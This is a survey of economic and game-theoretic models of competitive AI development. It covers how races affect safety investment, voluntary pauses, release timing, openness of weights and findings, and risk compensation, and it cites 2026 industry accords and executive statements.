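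Actual releases of AI models are less complete. A delay before publication restores some of the head start, and any research a laboratory keeps private gives it a reason to hurry again. Gan also leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign rivals. This could be a serious omission if China relies on American methods as heavily as AI Futures Project believes. For a domestic slowdown, that group recommends publishing mainly safety research. It wants publication to stop companies from disguising capability work as safety work, because a company that did this would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

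### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip company Nvidia. As Gan describes its text, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including in cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure these controls work, an independent outsider audits or evaluates them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

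The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, but Gan notes that its text leaves open the possibility that the commitments will later become law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

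The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, it doesn't change the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before. If the four layers of control became law, they would be binding, but each company would still set its own pace.

Audits could reduce the risk by getting laboratories to do more safety work. If every laboratory had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk in the race would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, using all their remaining computing power. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. Laboratories would also offset part of the benefit of more productive safety research. If each month of it yielded a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63 percent at an unchanged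 speed, but the laboratories would speed up and raise it to 66 percent.

The model can't show whether the accord will lead to more safety work, because it fixes the safety share. Gan has to fix it because the laboratories in the model earn nothing from customers, whereas real companies need that revenue. If the model's laboratories could choose the share, they would move all of the customers' computing power into safety without losing any revenue.

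The laboratories in the model also know from the start how dangerous each level of capability is, so an audit can't surprise them. A real auditor might discover that a system was much more dangerous than its developer believed, and the developer's board might then delay it. That could slow one company even under an accord with no speed limit. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so the company's rivals might never learn of the danger.

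## When developers stop and when they release

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. He said, "I think so." In another panel Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said of a slower pace, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, both men insisted they couldn't do it alone. Amodei thought it would be very hard to get an "enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". By "they" he meant foreign adversaries, not other American companies.

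Economists have modelled this predicament as a problem of timing. In their models, a developer chooses when to stop advancing its technology, or when to release what it has built, rather than how much to spend on safety.

### How far two firms go

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose technology advances at a steady speed until they stop for good. A firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. It also creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. The risk depends only on the more advanced technology, so if one firm stops, the risk continues until the other stops too. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

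A firm whose rival is not advancing keeps developing as long as the resulting percentage rise in its profits exceeds the hazard. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise its profits by 3 percent, and the hazard is 2 percent a month. A firm worth $100 billion would gain about $3 billion and expect to lose about $2 billion, so it continues. It stops when the hazard reaches 3 percent.

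If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has an upper limit, which is the level at which a firm would stop if it assumed that its rival would advance no further. Suppose firms A and B have both reached this limit. If A stops, B has nothing to gain by continuing, so B stops too. A therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping. If A continues instead, the best it can hope for is that B stays where it is, and even then the extra profit isn't worth the risk, so neither firm goes further.

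Development also continues at least to the point where a monopolist would stop. Fudenberg and Koh define a monopolist as a firm whose rival never got beyond the starting point. They assume that a stronger rival never reduces the proportional gain from advancing, so the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist. The two firms can't stop together before that point either, because each would gain by continuing a little longer than the other.

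The limits can be far apart. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology earns more money and takes customers from the rival, while the hazard grows exponentially. For one set of values they plot, their formulas give the following results, in arbitrary units of time.

| | Stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| **Both firms, under a binding agreement** | 1.0 | 22% |
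| **A monopolist** | 1.9 | 44% |
| **Two rivals that see each other stop** | 3.5 | 78% |

Under an agreement, the firms ignore the profit from taking each other's customers, since one firm's gain is the other's loss. Without an agreement, each firm takes that profit into account, and with these values both continue to the upper limit. If technology affected market shares more strongly, one firm would stop first and the other would continue a little further, but both would stop before the limit.

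The race therefore stays finite when the firms can see each other clearly, but this doesn't make it safe. Between 1.0 and 3.5, each firm would gain by continuing even if it knew the other had stopped.

The stopping rule also depends on where the danger comes from. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard persist after both firms stop, as it might if the systems already in use were dangerous. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard. If the hazard were a constant 4 percent a month, a firm that could raise its profits by 3 percent a month would never stop, because stopping would not reduce the hazard.

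### Slow news and doubtful rivals

When a company stops development, its rivals may not find out for some time and may keep advancing in the meantime. The company that stops first loses ground during this delay and remains exposed to the danger, so each company would rather stop second.

If news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Both firms always stop eventually if news is fast enough and some further conditions on profits and risk hold. On average, they overshoot the upper limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

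Even slow news can rule out endless racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, with a year as the unit of time, disaster strikes after one year on average if the firms keep going. Racing forever is worth 1.2 times a firm's current annual profit, stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.7 times, and stopping together is worth 10 times. Because a joint stop is worth so much more, endless racing can sustain itself only if the news takes more than 15 years on average. If the hazard were 40 percent lower, the limit would be seven years. Firms lose less by racing when the technology is less dangerous, so the news must arrive faster to rule out endless racing.

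Doubt about the rival is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks that the other may be irrational and never stop, perhaps because its leaders don't believe in the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, which depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. If news takes two years on average, the same example gives these boundaries:

- Below about 9 percent, nobody ever stops.
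- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may all stop on the same date, but they may also race forever. Neither wants to be the first to stop.
- Above 17 percent, a rational firm would rather stop first than join an endless race. Two rational firms may still fail to stop, but the chance of this shrinks quickly as trust grows. When each thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, it is at most 4 percent.

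As detection gets faster, outcomes can get worse before they improve. In the next table, only the speed of detection changes, and the chance that the rival is rational stays at about 8 percent.

| Average delay | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| **3 years** | They may stop together, or race forever |
| **1 year** | They always race forever |
| **3 months** | They race forever at most 56% of the time |

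If the firms have agreed on a date to stop, each can break the agreement by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If proof takes three years, waiting for it is too dangerous, so the firms can keep to the date. If it takes one year, the danger is low enough that both firms are tempted to wait, but then neither stops and there is never any proof. If it takes three months, a firm can risk stopping first because a rational rival will soon see that it has stopped and follow.

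Monitoring cannot fully replace trust. In this example, even with instant news, stopping first is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 5 percent chance of being rational. With a one-year delay, the required chance is 11 percent. These percentages are low because the assumed hazard is extreme. If the hazard is 45 percent lower, the 11 percent rises to 30 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh do not model restarting. A real company could resume training after a pause, so its rivals would have to keep trusting it for as long as the pause lasted.

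### Releasing early or testing first

A developer with a finished system can release it immediately or test it for longer. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies this choice over two periods. If a developer releases its system in the first period, everyone learns whether it is safe, and the developer can withdraw an unsafe system before the second. If the developer waits, it can run private tests, which never fail a safe system but may miss a flaw.

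A monopolist chooses the best release date for society if

harm to others ÷ the firm's liability = benefit to consumers ÷ the firm's profit.

Suppose a safe system brings the firm a profit of 10 and consumers a benefit of 30, while an unsafe one does total harm of 100. The firm receives a quarter of the total benefit from a safe system, so it should be liable for a quarter of the harm from an unsafe one, which is 25.

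If the firm had only one chance to release and could not run tests, then with a liability of 25 it would release whenever the risk of a flaw was below 29 percent. Society's limit is the same, because 40 ÷ (40 + 100) equals 10 ÷ (10 + 25). A firm liable for the full 100 would not release at any risk above 9 percent, and consumers would lose systems worth having.

The right level of liability isn't enough when two firms compete, because each also wants a head start. The first firm to release keeps more than half of the market when the other follows. It can improve its system with data from users, who may find it hard to switch. The two systems may also share flaws, since companies build them in similar ways.

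Suppose each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe system with the whole market to itself earns 10 per period, an unsafe one costs 10 in liability, and tests find every flaw. An early release loses 1 on average and reveals nothing that a test wouldn't, so the two firms' combined earnings would be highest if both waited. Choi and colleagues' formulas predict the following behaviour.

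| | First firm keeps 70% of the market | First firm keeps 80% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated flaws** | Both wait | Both wait, or both release early |
| **Identical flaws** | Both wait, or both release early | Both release early |

A head start helps a firm only if both systems turn out to be safe, because otherwise the firms don't compete in the second period. If the systems' flaws are unrelated, both are safe about 20 percent of the time. Keeping 80 percent of the market instead of 50 is worth 3, so the expected gain from releasing early is about 0.6, less than the loss of 1 from releasing alone. But if both firms release early, they split the market and each loses only 0.5. Each firm therefore releases early if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out.

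When the two systems have identical flaws, both are safe 45 percent of the time. The expected gain rises to 1.35, and each firm releases early whatever the other does, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

The result depends partly on assuming that a firm with half the market bears half the liability. This makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users. But if a single copy of an unsafe system could cause the whole catastrophe, releasing alongside a rival instead of alone would not reduce a firm's liability, and fear of missing out would have less effect.

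Competition can also lead to too few early releases. When tests are unreliable and the systems share flaws, a firm can learn about its own system by watching what happens to its rival's. Suppose the risk of a flaw is 59 percent, tests catch 80 percent of flaws, and the first firm to release keeps 60 percent of the market. Together the firms would earn 2.3 if both released early and 2.0 if both waited. But a firm that released early alone would earn 0.7, less than the 1.0 it would earn if both waited, so each waits for the other to release first.

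The delay is bad for the firms but not necessarily for the public. If a flaw caused total harm of 100 and a safe system brought total benefits of 40, society would also prefer both firms to wait. An early release is useful as an experiment only if people can recover from its failure.

### Deploying at a loss

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan considers a deployment that nobody can take back. Two players compete to deploy AGI. It is worth V if it is safe, which has a probability of π, and deploying it costs I. An unsafe system costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

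deploying first: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

following: −(1 − π) × D.

The catastrophe term cancels out, so a player prefers to deploy first whenever π × V is greater than I.

Suppose V is 25, I is 10, D is 100 and π is 80 percent. The expected payoff is −10 for deploying first and −20 for following, so the player deploys even though it expects to lose. It would break even only if AGI were worth 37.5, but it deploys at any value above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the *suicide region*. If D doubles to 200, the break-even value rises to 62.5 while the deployment threshold stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

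A player that considers itself safer than its rival is even more willing to deploy. If it thinks it has an 80 percent chance of success and its rival has a 70 percent chance, it expects to lose 30 by following. It would then deploy AGI of any positive value, because it believes it is protecting everyone from a more dangerous system.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a disaster that does serious but limited damage, is unlikely to stop the race. Players may conclude from it that D is larger than they thought, but D doesn't affect who wants to deploy first. If each player trusts itself more than its rival, the warning could even speed them up. Tan expects it to help only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable or having them share the prize.

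The argument assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys anyway. If the other player would also wait, waiting would have a payoff of 0, which is better than −10, and a larger D would make waiting even more attractive. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. But a warning shot might change what each player expects the other to do, and the model excludes this possibility by assumption.

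A disaster could also make developers less confident in their own systems. If π fell from 80 to 50 percent, a player would deploy only if AGI were worth more than 20, rather than 12.5. The player in the example would still deploy at 50 percent, but not below 40 percent.

There is some evidence from 2026 that a warning shot can slow a developer, at least briefly. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. But the White House accord that followed in September set no limit on the speed of development, which is closer to what Tan would predict.

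### What a pause would need

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the payoffs. In his example, a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until AGI was worth 62.5. The players would wait equally long if they faced a private liability of 200, twice the cost of the catastrophe to one player, or if the follower were guaranteed 40 percent of the prize. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough collateral to cover such a liability for a global catastrophe. Monitoring would help while the rival was far from ready, but a player that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

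In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms can sometimes pause without enforcement. If they release early only for fear of missing out, it is also an equilibrium for both to wait, so a credible assurance from each would be enough. But if a firm gains by releasing early whatever its rival does, it won't keep a promise to wait. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the first-mover advantage and making systems less alike, though they recognise that governments may have little control over either. This strengthens the case for direct rules on risky releases.

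The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face a similar divide. Before the upper limit, a firm would take advantage of a rival's pause, so only an enforceable agreement can stop the race. Beyond the limit, each firm wants to stop if the other does, and they need timely news about each other and enough trust. Hassabis and Amodei described this kind of preference, although an executive risks little by favouring a pause he doesn't expect to happen. Amodei's worry about foreign adversaries also fits the model, since a company probably learns less about a foreign laboratory and trusts it less.

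In July 2026 Amodei and senior figures at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). If those tools only helped companies detect sooner that a rival had stopped, each company might be tempted to wait for that proof before stopping itself. A penalty for training past the agreed date would make waiting less attractive.

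The models also differ on whether evidence of greater danger would help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard makes both limits come earlier, so firms that can see each other have reason to stop sooner. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe changes nothing, because each player already expects the other not to hold back.

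## What openness does to safety effort

An AI developer can be open in three ways: by revealing how capable its systems are, sharing the technical findings behind them, or publishing a finished model's weights. It can do one without the others, such as posting test scores while keeping its methods secret, or releasing weights without explaining how it trained the model.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) suggests that openness about safety techniques and a project's goals is plausibly good for both present and future generations. He is less sure about source code, science and capabilities. Openness about these could make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives, making it more likely that a developer can win only by skipping every safety method that slows development or reduces performance.

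### Knowing how capable rivals are

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when teams learn each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that the effect depends on how close the teams turn out to be. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close cut back on safety to get ahead.

The table gives the chance of disaster that their model implies for two developers that know each other's capability, when enmity is 0.9.

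| Decisiveness, m | Equal capability | Leader ahead by 0.5 | Leader ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 26% | 17% | 9% |
| **6** | 63% | 46% | 10% |
| **No limit** | 100% | 44% | 0% |

If the race is fully decisive, equal rivals give up all safety, while a leader that is ahead by 1 can be completely safe and still win. Secrecy removes both extremes. A weak developer takes risks because it might be only slightly behind, and a strong one is less safe than its lead would allow because it can't be sure of that lead.

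In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. At the threshold, a team with a score lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time. The threshold depends on the other values. With less enmity, public information can be safer even in a fully decisive race, as it is for two teams with an enmity of 0.5 in the original model's first example.

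Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because developers then know what extra effort will achieve. On that reasoning, a race to scale up a known training method is more decisive than a search for a new one, and disclosure becomes riskier as the route to advanced AI becomes clearer.

The Cold War provides examples of both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he offered no proof. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information might have prevented this race. In the case of satellites, information sped up the race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed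 the United States that a close rival was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he accelerated it after Sputnik, and the first American satellite followed four months later.

These cases show that information can change how fast countries race, but they are little evidence of how much safety anyone gave up. Public information is accurate in the model, but a real developer may gain by exaggerating its progress, as Khrushchev's boast suggests, or by hiding it, so disclosure needs some outside check. Even accurate information about a rival's capability doesn't show whether the rival has stopped development, which matters more for keeping a pause.

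### Trading discoveries for restraint

When a developer shares a technical finding, its rivals can use it. Stafford and Trager (2022) ask in *The IAEA Solution* whether a leading developer could trade its findings for a laggard's promise not to race.

In the model, two states accumulate AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the finder a lasting advantage. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the proposed pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the transformative discovery for itself. If either state breaks the pact, the race resumes.

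In one example, winning the race brings a state 1 in every later period, and losing costs it 4. Each state that does research costs both states an average of 0.25 per period in accidents, so the pact halves these losses. Whether the two states accept it depends on the gap:

- If the leader is one discovery ahead, the laggard refuses, because it has a good chance of overtaking.
- If the leader is two discoveries ahead, both accept.
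- If the leader is three or more ahead, it refuses, because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its findings.

Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. If the penalty for losing is only 1, the laggard accepts the pact however far behind it is, but the leader never does, because it has too little to fear from a race. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a pact.

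The leader could offer money instead, but this can fail where sharing works. A laggard that stops research and receives no findings falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to keep paying it. The laggard foresees this and starts racing before it falls too far behind. The leader foresees that too, so the deal collapses before it starts. If the leader makes a single large payment, the laggard can take the money and continue its research. Shared findings keep the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

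Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can survive some cheating. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if an accident happens. The laggard may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is far off or accidents are costly. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. A run of bad luck can then end the pact, because the laggard can't tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

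Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected and obtained a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. But alliances and security guarantees also contributed, and some historians doubt that the treaty was such a bargain. Some studies even find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

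The model doesn't include spending on safety. In it, a pact lowers risk by reducing the number of states doing dangerous research, although Stafford and Trager expect that a leader without a competitor would also feel less pressure to cut corners. The model also has only two players, whereas an AI company that stopped under such a pact could lose its place to a third company that never signed.

The pact works only if the laggard can't get the findings elsewhere. Publishing everything can also end a race, as in Gan's model, but only if every laboratory does it immediately. If only the leader publishes, the laggard gets the findings without promising anything. Open weights similarly weaken the leader's offer, because a laggard that can download a strong model needs the leader's help less.

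### Who publishes weights

Commercial incentives explain much about which models developers open. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), Qiu, Laufer and colleagues find that developers tend to keep stronger models closed because they can sell access to them. Developers have more reason to open weaker models, which other companies can then improve.

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, which in effect penalises closed ones. In Qiu and colleagues' theoretical model, if outside companies add little to an AI model's performance, the penalty needed to make its developer open it rises in proportion to that performance. A fixed penalty therefore mostly affects weaker AI models. Qiu and colleagues include safety work only as a cost of release, which rises with both openness and performance.

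*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the threat of a new competitor. A company that expects to lose its customers anyway opens its model fully and charges a high fee while it can. A company that wants to keep them restricts openness, because published tools and documentation would also help customers switch. Real companies have also changed how open they are. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark in April 2026, while OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 and kept its best ones closed.

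### A smaller prize, or less to lose

A free open model limits what a leading company can charge, which could make leading less valuable and slow the race. In *Navigating the Deployment Dilemma and Innovation Paradox*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) find that open models can either discourage closed developers from advancing or push them to advance faster.

An invented example shows how both could happen. Suppose a closed model scores 100 and an open one 90. If the open community always reaches 90 percent of the closed model's score, raising the closed score to 110 widens the lead only from 10 points to 11. If the open model's score stays at 90 whatever the company does, the same work doubles the lead to 20 points, so the company has more reason to do it.

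Open models can also make a race more dangerous by taking away companies' ordinary business. In Gan's example with three laboratories, a laboratory accepts a month of delay only if the delay removes a hazard of at least 8.25 percent. If free models halve the value of each laboratory's business but leave the prize for winning unchanged, Gan's formula raises this threshold to 10.75 percent, and the laboratories race harder because they have less to lose in a catastrophe. If free models instead cut the prize to a third of its value, the threshold falls to 4.5 percent, and the laboratories slow down.

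The second case may be closer to the present industry. Open models compete for today's customers, but they trail the best closed models and may do little to reduce the reward for building the most advanced AI first. A legal requirement to be open could have a similar effect. In Xu and colleagues' model, such a requirement can lead a company to stop trying to keep its customers and raise its fee instead. That company would have less future business to protect, although the model doesn't cover safety.

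### Less time to be careful

When Qiu and colleagues compared released models in 2025, open-weight models trailed closed ones by only several months, and this gap had persisted across model generations.

If this gap lasts, society will have only a few months after the release of a closed model with a dangerous ability to prepare for the day anyone can download a similar one. A leading company may also have less time for safety work if its rivals learn from open releases. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with an enmity of 0.5, cutting the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers its safety level from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent.

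### Scrutiny, misuse and releases that nobody can undo

Open weights let outside researchers study a model without the developer's permission. They can look for hidden faults, test repairs and check the developer's safety claims. A developer that expects this scrutiny has a reason to fix faults before release. But weights alone don't reveal the training data, and a researcher who finds a flaw can't make every user install a corrected version. A closed company could allow some of the same scrutiny by giving independent researchers deep access to its models.

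Openness also gives attackers the same access as defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares releasing a new model to everyone with giving it to defenders first, while attackers have only the previous generation. For each step in a series of models from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, releasing to defenders first was better in 80 to 95 percent of simulations, with the highest share at the step where offensive ability increased most. A developer can give defenders early access and publish the weights later, but after publishing them it can no longer limit who uses the model.

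The developer therefore has to build safeguards into the model itself before release. For example, it could leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This would be a form of safety tax, because the model would also be less useful for legitimate security work. The protection might not last, since anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

A developer can't recall weights that people have already copied. Xu and colleagues report that by August 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Choi and colleagues' model of early releases depends on the developer being able to withdraw an unsafe system after the first period, and publishing the weights removes that safeguard.

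In their earlier example, where a safe system earns 10 per period, an early release is worth 3.5 over two periods to a firm without rivals if it can withdraw an unsafe system, but −2 if it can't. Testing first is worth 4.5 in both cases. Since published weights can't be withdrawn, publishing them should make a developer test more, as long as the developer is liable for the harm that other people's copies do. If it isn't liable, the public bears the loss and the developer has little reason to wait.

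### Choosing what to open

Developers can usually share safety findings widely, because these make it easier for everyone to be careful, unless the findings also speed up capability research. For capability findings, a private exchange is better than publication if a trailing developer will accept restraint in return and is close enough behind for the leader to want a deal. If no such deal is possible, a leader that publishes alone mainly helps its rivals catch up.

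Revealing capabilities is safest early in a race, when small leads have little effect on the outcome, or when one developer is clearly ahead. Late in a close and decisive race, developers could instead report their capabilities confidentially to a government, which could then prepare without showing each company how close its rivals are.

The effect of publishing a model's weights depends heavily on what people can already download. A model weaker than the best open one probably gives attackers little new, and it gives researchers another model to study. A model stronger than any other open one would expand attackers' abilities more. The case for testing longer and giving defenders a head start is therefore strongest for the developer with the best open model.

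## What happens when alignment gets easier

Suppose researchers find a method that makes any given AI system half as likely to cause a disaster. If developers keep building the same systems with the same care, the risk halves. But they may respond by releasing stronger systems they would otherwise have held back, or by cutting their other safety work.

*Risk compensation* is taking more risk because a safety improvement has made risk-taking less dangerous. *Notes on risk compensation*, an online essay by the economist Philip Trammell, traces the idea to Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of other safety measures found little or no such effect.

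### Spending a safety gain on performance

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer AI. In their model, a developer chooses safety and performance together and can build a stronger system by accepting more risk. A cheaper safety method makes the existing system safer, but it also lets the developer build a stronger one at the original level of risk. According to Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with them, competition can eliminate the whole safety benefit.

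Two of the model's creators, Emery-Xu and Trager, worked with Jensen on a related model that allows a worked example. As before, the odds that a developer avoids a disaster are s = A × X^α ÷ p^θ, and its performance is p = B × Y^β, where X and Y are its compute for safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues add a contest, in which a developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of all developers' performance. Its expected payoff is

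σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X + Y),

where σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, d is the cost of a disaster relative to the prize, and r is the price of compute.

For two identical developers with α = β = 0.5, θ = 1 and d = 1, these formulas give an equilibrium in which

s² × (s − 5) = 6 × (A ÷ B)².

The table shows the chance of disaster when B is 1 and a breakthrough doubles A, the productivity of safety work.

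| Breakthrough | Risk before | Risk after, if developers change nothing | Risk after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A rises from 10 to 20** | 16.7% | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| **A rises from 1 to 2** | 29.6% | 16.7% | 27.5% |

When A rises from 10 to 20, each developer cuts its safety compute by a quarter and spends 40 percent more on performance. Together they cancel almost two fifths of the gain.

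When A rises from 1 to 2, developers give back 84 percent of the gain. Safety is so hard at first that it takes up 96 percent of their compute, so most of the compute needed for a stronger system goes to making it safe. Halving the difficulty of safety greatly reduces the compute needed to improve performance, and developers raise performance by 78 percent. In this example, a breakthrough of a given size therefore helps least where alignment is hardest.

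Developers can trade a safety gain for better performance only if they have room to improve performance. Modeling Cooperation calls the level at which further improvement becomes prohibitively expensive the *performance boundary*. Companies that care little about safety may already be at this boundary, in which case any safety improvement lowers the risk. More careful companies stop short of it, and a small safety improvement may only lead them to push performance closer to the boundary. Safety research could therefore help most when companies are careless.

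In rare cases, a safety improvement raises total risk in the tradeoff model. This happens only if the method works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula for who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

### A single developer can do the same

Trammell's essay shows that risk compensation doesn't require a rival. Outsiders first do an amount of safety work S, and a single laboratory then chooses a level of capability C. Its system is safe with probability e^(−C/S). The laboratory values a safe outcome at C + k and a catastrophe at 0, so k measures how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. Its best choice is

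C = S − k,

or no AI at all if S is less than k.

If k is 0, the laboratory raises C in step with S, and the chance of survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work the outsiders do. If k is 1, safety work can lower the chance of survival. The laboratory builds nothing while S is below 1, so survival is certain, but the chance falls to 61 percent when S is 2 and to 47 percent when S is 4. Safety work is sure to help only if k is negative, meaning that the laboratory considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

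The laboratory has a sensible reason to accept the extra danger. It gets a more valuable system in return, so its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.9 as S goes from 1 to 4. People who shared its values and its benefits might make the same choice.

These results are extreme partly because capability has no upper limit in the basic model. Suppose C can't exceed 3. The laboratory reaches that limit when S is 4. Beyond that point, more safety work raises the chance of survival, which reaches 69 percent when S is 8. Aviation probably followed a similar path. Few people would fly if aircraft crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more flights and more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer without making pilots reckless, because reckless flying has almost no benefit for passengers.

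### When states gamble on risky technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states competing for a military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge grows over time through three levels. At any point, a state can use the strongest version of the technology it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the highest level, the technology always works and is perfectly safe. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the competition reduces a state's utility by e, which represents the states' enmity and is less than 1.

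In one example, one state starts a level ahead and e is 0.3. The last column gives the overall chance of disaster that the parameters imply.

| Risk each time a state uses its strongest version | What the states do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| **22%** | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version | 4% |
| **18%** | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both use the strongest | 9% |
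| **16%** | Both use their strongest version immediately | 17% |
| **6%** | Both use their strongest version immediately | 6% |

Lowering the risk of the strongest version from 22 to 16 percent quadruples the overall risk, because both states stop waiting and use it. Once both are using it, further improvements lower the overall risk, but even at 6 percent the overall risk is higher than it was at 22 percent. The table shows the safest available equilibrium, which real rivals might not reach.

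Safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states are already willing to use their strongest technology. Friendlier states hold back more, so they have more caution to give up when safety improves slightly. Higher enmity still never lowers the overall risk in the model.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a laggard can be more dangerous than an equal. In another example, a leader can use a weaker version with a 1 percent chance of disaster per attempt, while a laggard that wants the same power faces 11 percent. If a fifth of these attempts end the race, in victory or disaster, the laggard gambles when enmity is above about 0.54. At an enmity of 0.9, the overall risk of disaster is 29 percent, but it would fall to 5 percent if the laggard caught up, because it could then get the same power more safely.

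If enmity is lower, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, the laggard waits. In that case, catching up increases the shared risk because it brings a second state into the contest. If the laggard gambles, the leader may take more risk itself to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Fully autonomous weapons could be a real-world example of risk compensation between states. Stafford and colleagues note that major military powers have refrained from deploying them, for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial safety advance might lead governments to deploy these weapons while they are still quite dangerous.

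### The price of compute

A government or cloud company could also try to influence safety by changing the price of computing power. Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, raising this price lowers the risk only if θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, is greater than α ÷ β. The required safety tax rises with performance under the same condition.

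In the example with A at 10 and B at 1, cutting the price of compute from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points if θ is 0.5, has no effect if θ is 1, and raises the risk by 0.8 points if θ is 1.5. Cheaper compute increases both safety work and performance, and when θ is high, the added performance creates more danger than the added safety work removes.

Subsidising a single developer can make the race much safer, but the subsidy may have to be very large. With θ at 1, halving the price for one of the two developers lowers the risk only from 16.7 to 16.5 percent. A 99 percent discount lowers it to 10.5 percent, because the favoured developer is now so likely to win that it can concentrate on safety. When safety is more expensive, a small subsidy can increase the risk. The case for a very large subsidy also assumes that a dominant developer has no reason to hurry except to win.

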